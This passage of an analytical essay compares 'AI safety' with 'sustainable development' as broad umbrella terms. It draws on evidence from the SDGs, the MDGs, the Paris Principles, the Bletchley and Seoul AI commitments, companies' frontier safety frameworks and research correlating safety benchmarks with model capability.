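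The companies were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to an essay published in July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, so they were not just a response to Coxon. Such a body could make "safe" a standard that a model could fail. If the companies controlled the tests, it could also make their own definition of "safe" official.

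### Do firms imitate only words that matter?

Defenders of broad terms can reply that companies would not bother to misuse a term that had no influence. If companies want to look safe, "safety" must still matter to customers, employees or governments. On this view, washing is a sign that the term still has influence, and companies can be expected to stop using it once that influence is gone.

OpenAI's word counts allow a rough test. Its use of "safe" and "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023, the year when governments took up the subject at Bletchley. These are raw totals, so OpenAI may simply have published more, but its use of "alignment" fell from 57 to 37 over the same period. The rise therefore supports the reply. (An earlier peak in 2019 came largely from Safety Gym, a research tool, and probably had little to do with public pressure.)

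The count for "ethics" fits less well. By 2019 governments, companies and other organisations had published dozens of sets of AI ethics principles, so the word was respected, yet OpenAI used it only twice on its website that year. Companies seem to choose among respected words, and they may prefer those that commit them to less.

It is also unclear whether companies abandon a word when it loses favour. In February 2025, the American vice president J. D. Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". At the pace of the first seven months, OpenAI's count for "safety" in 2025 would reach about 550, a fifth lower than in 2024. But its counts for "policy" and "trustworthy" were falling at about the same rate, so OpenAI does not seem to have turned against "safety" in particular.

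Even if the reply is right that companies copy a word because people trust it, enough copying can destroy that trust. Khlaaf and West think something like this happened to "safety". In the same passage of his speech, Vance dismissed safety and called for "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering. They argue that he could do both because AI developers had detached the word from its engineering meaning. This is plausible, though a politician who opposed regulation might have dismissed safety under any definition.

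Companies can still be sued over the word "safe". In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT was, especially for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that the states are attacking what the company said about its product, and do not have to show that the model is dangerous. The claims are untested, but if the states win, they will have shown that a company can fail to live up to the word "safe", at least when it uses the word to sell something.

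## The view that separate problems need separate names

A broad term can also do harm without anyone exploiting it. Some critics think putting different kinds of problems under one name makes each harder to solve. They would split the term into narrower ones or drop it.

In 2024, Albergotti collected several complaints of this kind about "AI safety". He quoted Yudkowsky, who wanted to keep preventing extinction separate from work such as making banks' AI lend fairly, and Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, who advised, "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

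### Different problems, different experts

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check that companies' products were safe and cut carbon emissions. An inspector who knows how to guard a saw blade has no special knowledge of any of these. Albergotti argues that, similarly, the people who try to keep criminals from making bioweapons with AI probably shouldn't decide how diverse a chatbot's pictures are.

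This argument supports separate jobs better than it supports separate names. A health ministry employs surgeons, statisticians and food inspectors under one name without expecting them to do each other's work. A shared name does harm if it leads managers or funders to treat experts as interchangeable, and Albergotti does not show that this has happened in AI.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose using "safety" for preventing unintended harm and "security" for resisting deliberate attacks, and explain why the two need different expertise. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob recalculates to see whether noise has changed anything. But Eve can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared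 only with Bob. An engineer who has planned only for noise will therefore miss Eve's attack.

Lin and colleagues divide the field differently from Yudkowsky. They keep both biased lending and human extinction under "safety", because either could be unintended, so the two projects that Yudkowsky most wanted to separate still share a name. Some cases also fit the proposed definitions badly. A fraudster who asks an ordinary chatbot to write a convincing letter intends harm but does not attack the chatbot's data, algorithms or operation. Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse as a security problem, although their formal definition of security covers only attacks on the system.

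### One name for two questions

The Oxford economist Wilfred Beckerman thought that "sustainable development" confused whether an activity can continue with whether it is worth doing. Beckerman (1994), in *'Sustainable Development': Is it a Useful Concept?*, gives the example of a mine in a poor country. The mine will run out, but people may need the income to survive and to pay for farms and schools, so they ought to dig it. A forestry project can replant every tree and still waste money if cutting and transport cost more than the timber earns. He wanted "sustainable" to be a purely technical description that did not imply approval.

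Beckerman also argued that the term "sustainable development", as environmentalists used it, was either morally repugnant or redundant. He took strong sustainability to mean preserving everything in nature, which would require a government to spend vast sums saving every one of several million beetle species while people went without clean water. Weak sustainability avoids this by allowing compensation for lost nature. But the test of adequate compensation is people's welfare, so he thought governments might as well aim at welfare directly, as economists had long recommended.

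Some defenders of the weak version had added that welfare must never fall. Beckerman thought this irrational. Suppose one career pays $30,000 every year, and another pays $50,000 at first, then $40,000 for a few years, then $60,000. The second career is the better choice because it pays more than the first in every year, even though its pay falls at one point.

The example is less convincing for generations, because one can gain at another's expense. If three generations have 10 units of welfare each, the total is 30. If they have 20, 15 and 5, the total is 40, but the last generation has half as much as on the first path. Adding up welfare favours the second path and a rule against decline forbids it, so the rule isn't redundant, though it may be wrong.

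Beckerman could reply that economists can give extra weight to the welfare of worse-off generations, and he allows "welfare" to include justice and freedom. In his reply to Beckerman, published with two others as *Discussion of Wilfred Beckerman's article 'Sustainable Development'* (Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski, 1995), Jacobs pointed out that maximising welfare in so wide a sense just means achieving the best society possible. Nobody opposes that, so Beckerman had replaced one umbrella ideal with another.

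Daly objected to Beckerman's beetle example. He called a duty to preserve everything "absurdly strong sustainability" and said Beckerman had made it up as a straw man. Daly's own version rests on the point that natural and built wealth mostly complement each other, so extra fishing boats are no use when few fish are left. It leads to practical rules, such as the foresters' old limit on harvesting and a similar rule that waste should not exceed what nature can absorb.

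Daly agreed with Beckerman about the weak version of sustainable development, so Beckerman's dilemma is a strong objection to that version, though it fails against Daly's. But Daly kept the term by giving it a much narrower meaning than governments had, which is close to what critics of broad terms want.

### A list without an order

Jacobs conceded that sustainability contains no rule for choosing between parts of the environment when people cannot protect them all. They have to bring in another principle, such as relieving present suffering. (Faced with Beckerman's choice, he would pick the drinking water.)

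The SDGs have the same gap on a larger scale. Bjørn Lomborg, who runs the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that compares policies by cost and benefit, argued in the World Economic Forum's *What are the smartest goals for sustainable development?* (2015) that having 169 priorities is like having none. To fill the gap, his centre asked 82 economists and 44 other specialists to estimate what the proposed targets would achieve for each dollar spent. A panel that included two Nobel laureates then chose 19 targets, which are listed in the centre's *Nobel Laureates Guide to Smarter Global Targets to 2030*. By Lomborg's figures, a dollar spent on treating tuberculosis does $43 of good and a dollar spent on protecting coral reefs does $24. The 19 targets together return about $32 per dollar, compared with $7 for money spread evenly over all 169.

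That comparison overstates the short list's advantage, because governments were unlikely to divide their money evenly among 169 targets. The ranking also requires putting a price on a child's life and on a reef, which revives the old dispute about whether prices capture what matters. Still, people can challenge a ranking that uses numbers. Clean water, Beckerman's example of an urgent need, is not among the 19, and anyone who thinks it should be can ask to see the estimate.

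Lomborg (2015), in *Should we cut back the SDG targets?*, predicted that leaders would go home and pick a few targets anyway. If he was right, calling the goals "indivisible" only let each government rank them without explaining its choices.

Giving problems separate names would not rank them either. If tuberculosis and coral reefs had separate campaigns, a finance minister would still have to divide money between them. Lomborg could compare them because they were on the same list, so his proposal supports ranking the goals within a broad term more than it supports splitting the term up.

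### Guilt by association

Problems grouped under one name also share a reputation. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti that "AI safety" might become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI", because the term covered both political subjects such as content moderation and less political ones such as bioweapons. Google's Gemini model had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates worried that such incidents hurt the whole safety movement.

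David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 research agenda on existential safety, thinks this has since happened. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He isn't sure how well the tactic has worked, but says it led some people to rebrand their work as "AI security".

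The American rejection of the SDGs, which included the goals on hunger and clean water, is a similar case. Newsday reported Heartney's complaint that "gender" and climate ideology "pervade the SDGs". But he also objected to global governance, and a separate United Nations goal on hunger might still have provoked that objection. The evidence for guilt by association is therefore better for AI safety, although Krueger gives his own impression and has not measured the effect.

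Grouping problems under one name can also help an unpopular one. Nelson told Albergotti that addressing the everyday harms in her broad definition had some support from both American parties, so people worried about extinction might benefit from having their concern grouped with those harms.

### What a split would cost

Defenders of broad terms answer that a narrower term will have fewer supporters. Henryk Skolimowski, one of Beckerman's critics, thought the greatest virtue of "sustainable development" might be that everybody found it palatable, including people who disliked both business as usual and attacks on all development.

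The negotiations over the SDGs are good evidence for this objection. PassBlue's *Can good governance become a global development goal* (2014) reports that the British prime minister, David Cameron, wanted no more than a dozen goals in 2014. According to edie, an environmental news site, he was later reported to want 10, with the environmental goals apparently most at risk, and a parliamentary committee urged the government to respect the existing proposal. The United Nations Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, kept all 17 goals but grouped their contents under six themes to make them easier to explain. IPS's *U.N.'s 17 Sustainable Development Goals Remain Intact* (2014) reports that the World Wildlife Fund congratulated him, while Oxfam complained that he had given too little emphasis to inequality and climate change.

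Many targets were on the list because somebody had asked for them. Lomborg calls the target on sustainable tourism "peripheral". Negotiators added it while revising the draft, after several delegations called for it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations talks. Deleting it would have shortened the list only slightly and given those delegations a reason to reopen other targets.

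In March 2015 the Group of 77 and China (2015), a bloc of 134 developing countries, refused even technical amendments to the targets, warning that making them "risks unraveling the entire Report". It repeated the warning in July. A bloc that likes a text has reason to exaggerate the danger of changing it, but an outside critic also thought the danger was real. Conversable Economist's *Development targets 169 or 19* (2015) called the targets more a wish-list than a policy agenda, but accepted that changing them had apparently become politically impossible.

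Lomborg's own lists suggest that environmental groups might have left. In 2015, four of his 19 targets came under the heading "Planet". By 2023 his centre was recommending 12 policies, none mainly about the environment. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Halftime for the Sustainable Development Goals 2016-2030* puts their cost at $35 billion a year and estimates that they would save 4.2 million lives annually. Lomborg told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *It's Halftime for the Sustainable Development Goals*, that climate measures do much less good for the money. The 12 policies may well be an excellent use of $35 billion, but environmental groups would have had little reason to campaign for them.

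Splitting "AI safety" into separate terms in 2024 would probably have been less disruptive than splitting "sustainable development", because governments had not negotiated a package of 169 targets under the name "AI safety". People who use different names for their work can also support the same rule on testing. Lin and colleagues accept that the broad sense of "AI safety" is useful in public debate and high-level policy. They want more precision mainly because researchers, funders and regulators have to match a remedy to a risk.

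### New names widen too

A narrower name may broaden over time. Hirsch and Levin noticed that "performance" seemed to have replaced "effectiveness" and to mean much the same thing, and Krueger describes something similar in his field.

Krueger says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they were trying to gain legitimacy by including ordinary problems, such as self-driving car crashes. This partly succeeded, but it diluted the term, and others then popularised "existential safety" in response. When Krueger joined the British government's institute as a founding research director, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

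"Alignment" was another attempt at a narrow name. It originally referred to the hard technical problem of building an AI system whose aims match a person's so well that the person can safely delegate to it. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger says people now use the word in several ways, which causes important confusions. A researcher recently told him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Meanwhile, people have gone back to using "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction, although it still covers other concerns.

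Governments can also replace a broad name with an even broader one. In 2025 the United States asked the drafters of several disarmament resolutions to change "achieving SDGs" to "achieving global prosperity", a goal it said could have united everyone. The drafters refused. Unlike "global prosperity", the SDGs at least have targets and deadlines.

Aguirre's advice is less exposed to this problem. Researchers have a reason to stretch "alignment" because it names a field with money and prestige, but few people gain by calling something else a "deepfake", which names a particular thing. Legislators can also make a narrow term's meaning more stable by defining it in law. But specific names cover only the dangers people have already noticed, while an institute with "safety" in its name can be asked to look for new ones.

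## Does agreement on an open-ended goal lead to action?

Defenders of broad terms expect people who agree on a goal to start working towards it, while critics expect the most powerful of them to carry on as before. Researchers have studied what happened after several such agreements, most thoroughly for the Sustainable Development Goals.

### What governments did about the SDGs

In 2022 a team of 61 scholars published an assessment of more than 3,000 studies of the SDGs, which had appeared between 2016 and April 2021. They were less interested in whether hunger or pollution had fallen than in whether the goals had changed politics. They covered five areas: global governance, domestic politics, how well policies and institutions fit together, the inclusion of vulnerable people and countries, and the protection of the planet's ecosystems. In each area they looked for three kinds of effect:

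- Effects on debate, as when ministers or companies start to describe their plans in terms of the goals.
- Effects on law and policy, as when a government changes a regulation because of the goals.
- Effects on institutions, as when a government creates a department or programme to pursue the goals, or reorganises an existing one.

The scholars found that the SDGs had mostly affected debate. By then 176 countries had presented a voluntary review of their progress to the United Nations, and officials everywhere talked about "leaving no one behind". A few governments had also reorganised slightly. The Netherlands set up coordinating bodies within central agencies, and Germany promoted exchanges between ministries. But new laws were rare, and there was little evidence that governments, apart from some local authorities, had reallocated substantial amounts of money. Environmental policy changed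 least. Four years after the SDGs were agreed, South Africa adopted an energy plan under which coal would still supply 59% of its electricity in 2030.

Governments also tended to choose the goals that matched what they were already doing. Paraguay adopted its National Development Plan for 2030 in 2014, a year before the SDGs, and never merged the two, so the aims they share are not evidence that the SDGs shaped the plan. The government worked on the SDGs mostly with agribusiness companies and gave civil society groups no meaningful way to take part. This is close to what critics such as Lélé and Redclift had feared, since the government could use the language of the goals while the same people kept making the decisions.

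Defenders of broad terms can point to findings that campaigners in several countries used the goals to hold their governments to account, and that cities often did more than national governments. These groups had little power of their own, so a promise their government had already made was useful to them.

The scholars' conclusion that the goals had only limited political impact is fairly solid, because they found little effect even though many of the studies exaggerated it by crediting the SDGs with any matching change after 2015. The timing is a bigger problem for this conclusion, since the studies stop about a third of the way through the 15 years that governments had given themselves, and budgets and laws change slowly. But funding has hardly caught up since then, as official development aid had its largest annual fall on record in 2025.

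### A shorter list

The eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which ran until 2015, are a natural comparison. They grew out of a broad declaration that world leaders adopted in 2000, but several of their targets were narrow and numerical. One was to cut the death rate of children under five by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015.

Sceptics objected to crediting the MDGs with the progress that followed. They said that it would have happened anyway, that China and India accounted for most of it, and that it came from economic growth. *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) tested the first two objections by calculating how fast each developing country had been improving before the goals, extending that trend to 2015, and comparing it with what happened.

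Suppose 100 of every 1,000 children in a country died before the age of five in 2000, and the rate had been falling by 1% a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 86 in 2015. If it fell by 3% a year instead, it would have reached about 63. The method counts the difference, 23 children in every 1,000, as lives saved by faster progress. A change of this size is realistic, since the average annual fall in child mortality sped up by more than two percentage points in low-income countries and in sub-Saharan Africa.

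Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* later updated the earlier figures. It estimated that faster progress saved between 20.9 and 30.3 million lives, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

| Deaths avoided through faster progress | Millions |
|---|---|
| Children under five | 9.7 to 18.7 |
| HIV/AIDS | 7.7 |
| Tuberculosis | about 3.2 |
| Mothers | 0.4 to 0.7 |

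At least 74 million more children also finished primary school than would have if earlier trends had continued. The objection about China and India fails for the health goals because so much of the speed-up happened in Africa.

The objection that progress would have happened anyway is harder to dismiss. The estimate for children is 18.7 million if the earlier trend is taken from 1990 to 2000, but only 9.7 million if it is taken from 1996 to 2001. Progress must therefore have been speeding up in the late 1990s, before anyone had agreed on the goals. Even the lower figure is a very large number of children, but the method can't show why they lived. HIV drugs became much cheaper in those years, and in 2003 the United States began a huge programme to pay for them. The MDGs may have encouraged such spending, or the same concern about AIDS and poverty may have produced both the spending and the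 goals. McArthur and Rasmussen are careful to say that they measured what changed and not why. (McArthur had managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised on how to achieve the goals, and discloses this.)

The results also varied between goals. The MDGs included an open-ended target to "integrate the principles of sustainable development" into national policies and reverse the loss of environmental resources, with no figure for how much. McArthur and Rasmussen found no systematic sign of faster progress on their environmental measures, forest cover and protected land. A numerical target was not enough to ensure faster progress either, because drinking water had one and its record was mixed.

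Nobody can observe what would have happened from 2000 to 2015 without the MDGs, or since 2015 without the SDGs. Friedman suggested in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals* that this was one reason so few people had tried to evaluate the MDGs. Every country had the same goals at the same time, so researchers have no group of countries without the goals to compare with the rest. They can only compare countries with their own past, and too much else changed after 2000 for that comparison to establish the goals' effect.

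### Firm and loose terms in the same text

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing terms within one agreement. If governments carry out the firmly worded terms and ignore the loosely worded ones, the general mood of the time is a poor explanation for the difference, because it was the same for both.

The comparison is usually misleading, though, because diplomats save loose wording for commitments their governments will find difficult. A firm term may succeed only because it required something easy. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) examines an agreement that largely avoids this problem because its drafters were in a hurry.

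In October 1991, fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris to discuss national human rights institutions, independent public bodies that investigate abuses and advise on laws. Few of them represented governments, and few expected to produce an agreement. They spent two days describing how their institutions worked. Meanwhile, four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted a set of principles, which the meeting adopted without debate on the third day. The drafters knew so little about the ombudsmen common in Latin America that they left out or played down many features of those offices. One person close to the talks explained, "we didn't have Google". Two years later, the UN General Assembly endorsed these Paris Principles unchanged in a non-binding resolution.

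Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that help such an institution to stay independent and do its work, and checked which of them 107 countries had adopted. They sorted the safeguards by how the Principles treated them:

- Eight were firm, mostly introduced by "shall". One was that the institution should advise on legislation.
- Nine were loose, often introduced by "may". One was the power to hear complaints from individuals.
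- Five did not appear at all, including protection of the institution's leaders from dismissal without cause.

The firm safeguards do not seem to have been easier than the loose ones. Experts rated the two groups almost equally difficult, at 2.54 for firm and 2.53 for loose on a five-point scale. Institutions founded before the Paris meeting had, on average, 63% of the safeguards that became firm and 64% of those that became loose. Which safeguards got firm wording therefore seems to have been close to accidental.

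Firm wording still made a large difference. Among institutions founded after the meeting, the chance of having a given safeguard was 74% if the Principles stated it in firm terms and 55% if they did not mention it. Safeguards stated in loose terms were no more likely to be adopted than those left out. The gap was widest in authoritarian states, where the chance was 81% for safeguards stated firmly and 42% for those left out.

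Comparing institutions founded before and after the meeting gives a more troubling result.

| Chance that an institution had a given safeguard | Founded before | Founded after |
|---|---|---|
| Firm terms, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm terms, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Loose terms, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Loose terms, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

Authoritarian governments seem to have given their new institutions more of the safeguards that the Principles firmly recommended and fewer of the others. Linos and Pegram think these governments wanted to look respectable without creating a body that could really trouble them. A loosely worded term may therefore be worse than none, because a reluctant government can see from it what it can safely leave out.

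Chile, for example, created its institution in 2009, and the country's president stressed that the law adhered strictly to the Paris Principles. But the law gave the institution no power to hear complaints from individuals. A minister defended this by pointing out that such a power was "not indispensable" under the Principles (Linos and Pegram's translation of the gist of his argument). A UN representative objected that every other such institution in Latin America had it. Without the Principles, Chile would probably have copied its neighbours and included it.

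The before-and-after figures are less certain than the others, because the countries in the two groups differ and only 30 of them were authoritarian. The study also counts powers written into law, which a government may still prevent an institution from using. The first comparison is much stronger and is the best available evidence of what is lost through loose wording. Linos and Pegram could detect no effect from the loose wording, although negotiators usually accept such wording in the hope that it will achieve at least part of what firm wording would.

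They suspect that firm terms worked partly because somebody was checking. The institutions' own network gave an "A" grade to members that had all the firmly recommended features. The grade brought status and the right to speak in some UN bodies, but apparently no money, and campaigners could use a poor grade to embarrass a government. A network cannot easily grade members on features that they only "may" have.

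Firm wording can also delay action. Linos and Pegram found tentative signs that Pakistan, Iran and China might have created institutions sooner if the firm terms of the Paris Principles had been looser. The SDGs avoided this problem by letting each government set its own national targets. If governments treat that freedom as they treated the loose terms of the Paris Principles, the least change will come from those that have the most to do. The 61 scholars found roughly this pattern.

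### From Bletchley to Seoul

AI policy has a similar pair of texts, one general and one specific, made six months apart. The general one is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed in November 2023. It lists many concerns but sets no tasks or deadlines for them, so nobody can show that a signatory has failed on fairness or privacy.

The declaration's narrower agenda on frontier AI was more productive. Governments had promised to build shared scientific evidence, and an international group of experts has since published regular reports, including *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, but this was a promise to agree on thresholds later. The British and American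 safety institutes are more substantial, but like Paraguay's plan they were already under way, so the declaration can hardly have caused them.

Companies made more specific promises at Seoul. Sixteen signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more joined later. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), were voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

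Twelve of the twenty published a framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that tests AI models, six still had nothing published soon after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted the same number of defaulters, including all three Chinese signatories. In July 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published a framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Mistral publish one.

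It is hard to say how many of the twelve would have published anyway. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. But companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the deadline is the obvious explanation for at least some of those announcements. For a voluntary promise with no penalty, 60% is a respectable result, and anyone can check it.

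The contents are less impressive. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These are harsh standards for a young industry, as they acknowledge. But a company that copied the best feature of each rival's framework would have scored 54%, so much of the gap is a matter of choice. (Most of them work for SaferAI, a group that helped to write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third.)

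The Seoul text can be split into individual terms, as Linos and Pegram did with the Paris Principles, and the companies treated those terms very differently.

*Publishing by a date.* This was firm, cheap and easy to check, and most signatories did it.

The text said that "it should be possible to assess" whether a model had crossed a threshold. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The companies didn't necessarily break a promise, because the text let them base thresholds on what a model can do instead of on how much harm is likely.

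Companies had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". None scored above 25% for giving outsiders a say in how it tests its models.

The companies promised in firm terms not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case, but each judged for itself whether that case had arisen. Under most frameworks, the company only "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because a rival might not pause.

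Companies had also promised to give public reasons when their approach changed. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published a long justification. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. xAI's February 2025 draft used "would" for many of its commitments, but by August it had changed this to "may". Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, but later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

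The pattern only partly matches the Paris Principles. Companies neglected the loose terms, as authoritarian governments had, but they also retreated from a firm one when it threatened to become burdensome. In Paris the firm and loose terms were about equally hard to carry out, so the effect of wording was easier to see. At Seoul the firm term that most companies kept was also the easiest to carry out, so it is impossible to tell how much the wording contributed to their compliance. An earlier set of voluntary promises suggests that visibility also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies did best on measures such as watermarks, which show that content is AI-generated, and worst on securing their models against theft. Outsiders can look for a watermark, but they can't inspect a company's internal security.

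Judging Bletchley by Seoul's results would be unfair, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments took on an easier task than the governments that signed the Bletchley declaration. Publishing a document is much easier than protecting privacy in 28 countries. Seoul also followed from Bletchley, which started the series of summits, just as the MDGs followed a broad declaration. Countries that would never have accepted thresholds and deadlines in 2023 agreed to keep meeting, and the companies made their commitments at one of those meetings.

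The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Companies can use them to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, and a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Legislators could hardly have written that rule if the companies had promised only to be responsible. But the rule also gives companies a new reason to weaken their commitments when they revise the frameworks, for example by changing "would" to "may".

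## Do the goals under one name conflict?

Loose wording lets people neglect a shared goal, but they can also fail because work on one part of it sets back another. Critics who call an umbrella ideal contradictory may mean any of three things:

- Its aims are incompatible. A town cannot both preserve a valley and flood it for a reservoir, however much money it has.
- Its aims compete for money or attention. A hospital can treat both cancer and heart disease, but it can't spend the same dollar on both.
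- Its supporters distrust each other. Two charities may want compatible things and have separate donors, yet refuse to cooperate because each doubts the other's motives.

A larger budget would help the hospital, but it would not save the valley or make the charities trust each other. These problems are easy to confuse because people who compete for the same grants often come to think their aims are incompatible.

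### Economic growth and ecological limits

The best-known possible conflict is between economic growth and the protection of nature. In *The contradiction of the sustainable development goals*, Hickel (2019) examined whether Goal 8 of the SDGs, which he takes to mean global growth of 3% a year, is compatible with the goals on water, consumption, climate, oceans and life on land. He concluded that with growth at that rate, the world could not reduce its total resource use at all, or cut carbon dioxide emissions fast enough to limit warming to 2°C.

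The result depends on efficiency, as it does with the growth that the Brundtland commission called for. Over the SDGs' 15 years, people would have to cut the materials they use per dollar of output by 36% to keep total use constant, and by 52% to reduce it by a quarter. Neither cut is impossible by definition, so the dispute is about how fast efficiency can improve.

The 3% figure is Hickel's reading of Goal 8. The target is to sustain growth per head "in accordance with national circumstances", so a rich country could arguably meet it with very little growth. Hickel wants governments to remove the call for global growth, set targets for resource use per person that require large cuts in rich countries, and meet people's needs by reducing inequality.

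Economists use the word *decoupling* for growth that does less environmental damage. Decoupling is relative if the damage grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if the damage falls while the economy grows. If a country's output rises by 20% and its emissions rise by 5%, it has achieved relative decoupling, but it still emits more carbon dioxide each year than before.

The most encouraging evidence is about carbon dioxide. In *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British non-profit, compares 113 countries before and after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. These countries account for more than 97% of world output. The study counts the emissions from making each country's imports, so a country could not improve its record by moving its factories abroad.

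| | Decade before Paris | 2015 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute decoupling | 32 countries | 43 countries |
| Relative decoupling | 35 countries | 40 countries |

The figure in Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* combines countries with absolute decoupling and countries with only relative decoupling. The 43 countries with absolute decoupling produce 36% of the world's emissions, and those with only relative decoupling produce another 53%. Global emissions can therefore rise while 92% of the world economy is "decoupling".

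Some of the entries are also doubtful. In *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, Parrique objects to ECIU's description of Ireland as a "consistent decoupler" and points out that the Irish government does not report absolute decoupling. Irish growth is hard to measure because foreign companies book large profits there.

Even genuine cuts may be too slow. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, compared the progress of 11 high-income countries that had achieved absolute decoupling with what the Paris agreement requires. At the rates they had achieved, these countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. The required rate depends partly on each country's fair share of the remaining emissions, which is a moral question, but two centuries is too slow on any plausible answer.

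In the University of Leeds' *Green growth not happening in high-income countries*, Vogel and Hickel say that green growth is out of reach for these countries. Their data don't establish that forecast, because a country that replaces its coal plants can cut emissions much faster than it did before.

Raw materials are a harder case, because an economy can run on sunlight instead of coal but still needs steel, cement and sand. Hickel and Kallis (2019) reviewed historical trends and model projections and found that the evidence on resource use did not support green growth theory. Requena and Brockington (2026) examined each country's *material footprint*, which includes raw materials extracted abroad to make its imports. The Conversation's *Green Growth Claims Are Overstated* (2026) describes a study of over 100 countries across 50 years, and of Britain across more than 150 years. The long-term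 record was "much less reassuring" than the recent good news about decoupling.

The period a study covers can change its result. Suppose a country's material use falls from 100 million tonnes a year to 80 million when construction slumps, then climbs to 110 million over the next decade. If the economy grew slightly during the slump, a study ending then would find absolute decoupling, but one that also covered the next decade would not.

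Growth and limits therefore do not rule each other out the way preserving a valley and flooding it for a reservoir do. For carbon dioxide, the conflict is mainly over how fast emissions fall. For materials, the conflict is closer to outright, at least at 3% growth a year, because rich countries have rarely cut their material use while growing.

### Counting conflicts among the SDGs

Growth and limits are one pair of aims among many. In 2017, a team led by Prajal Pradhan at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tried to count the conflicts among all the SDGs, using official indicators for 227 countries and territories. The team counted a synergy when two indicators improved together and a trade-off when one improved as the other got worse. Synergies outnumbered trade-offs in most countries. Reducing poverty had synergies with most other goals, while responsible consumption and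 production had the most trade-offs.

This is good news for the SDGs, but less good than it looks, because much of the pattern may come from economic growth. As a country gets richer, fewer of its children die, more of them go to school and more homes get electricity. These indicators improve together even if none of them affects the others. The country also uses more materials and produces more waste, which explains why responsible consumption does so badly.

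A count also gives every pair equal weight. Fifty synergies between health and schooling would outnumber one trade-off between growth and a stable climate, but would not make up for it. Goals that improve together in the data can still compete for money. Health and schooling may both improve over 20 years, but a government with a shrinking aid budget still has to choose this year between a clinic and a school.

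### Does a more capable AI model score as safer?

The counterpart of green growth in AI is the hope that more capable models will also be safer. More capable models make fewer mistakes, which gives some support to this hope, but they are also more useful to criminals. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely capability and safety are related.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest, so the researchers could combine the scores into a single number that captured about 71% of the variation between models. They also adjusted the scores on each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. They then ranked the models by general ability and by each safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two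 rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
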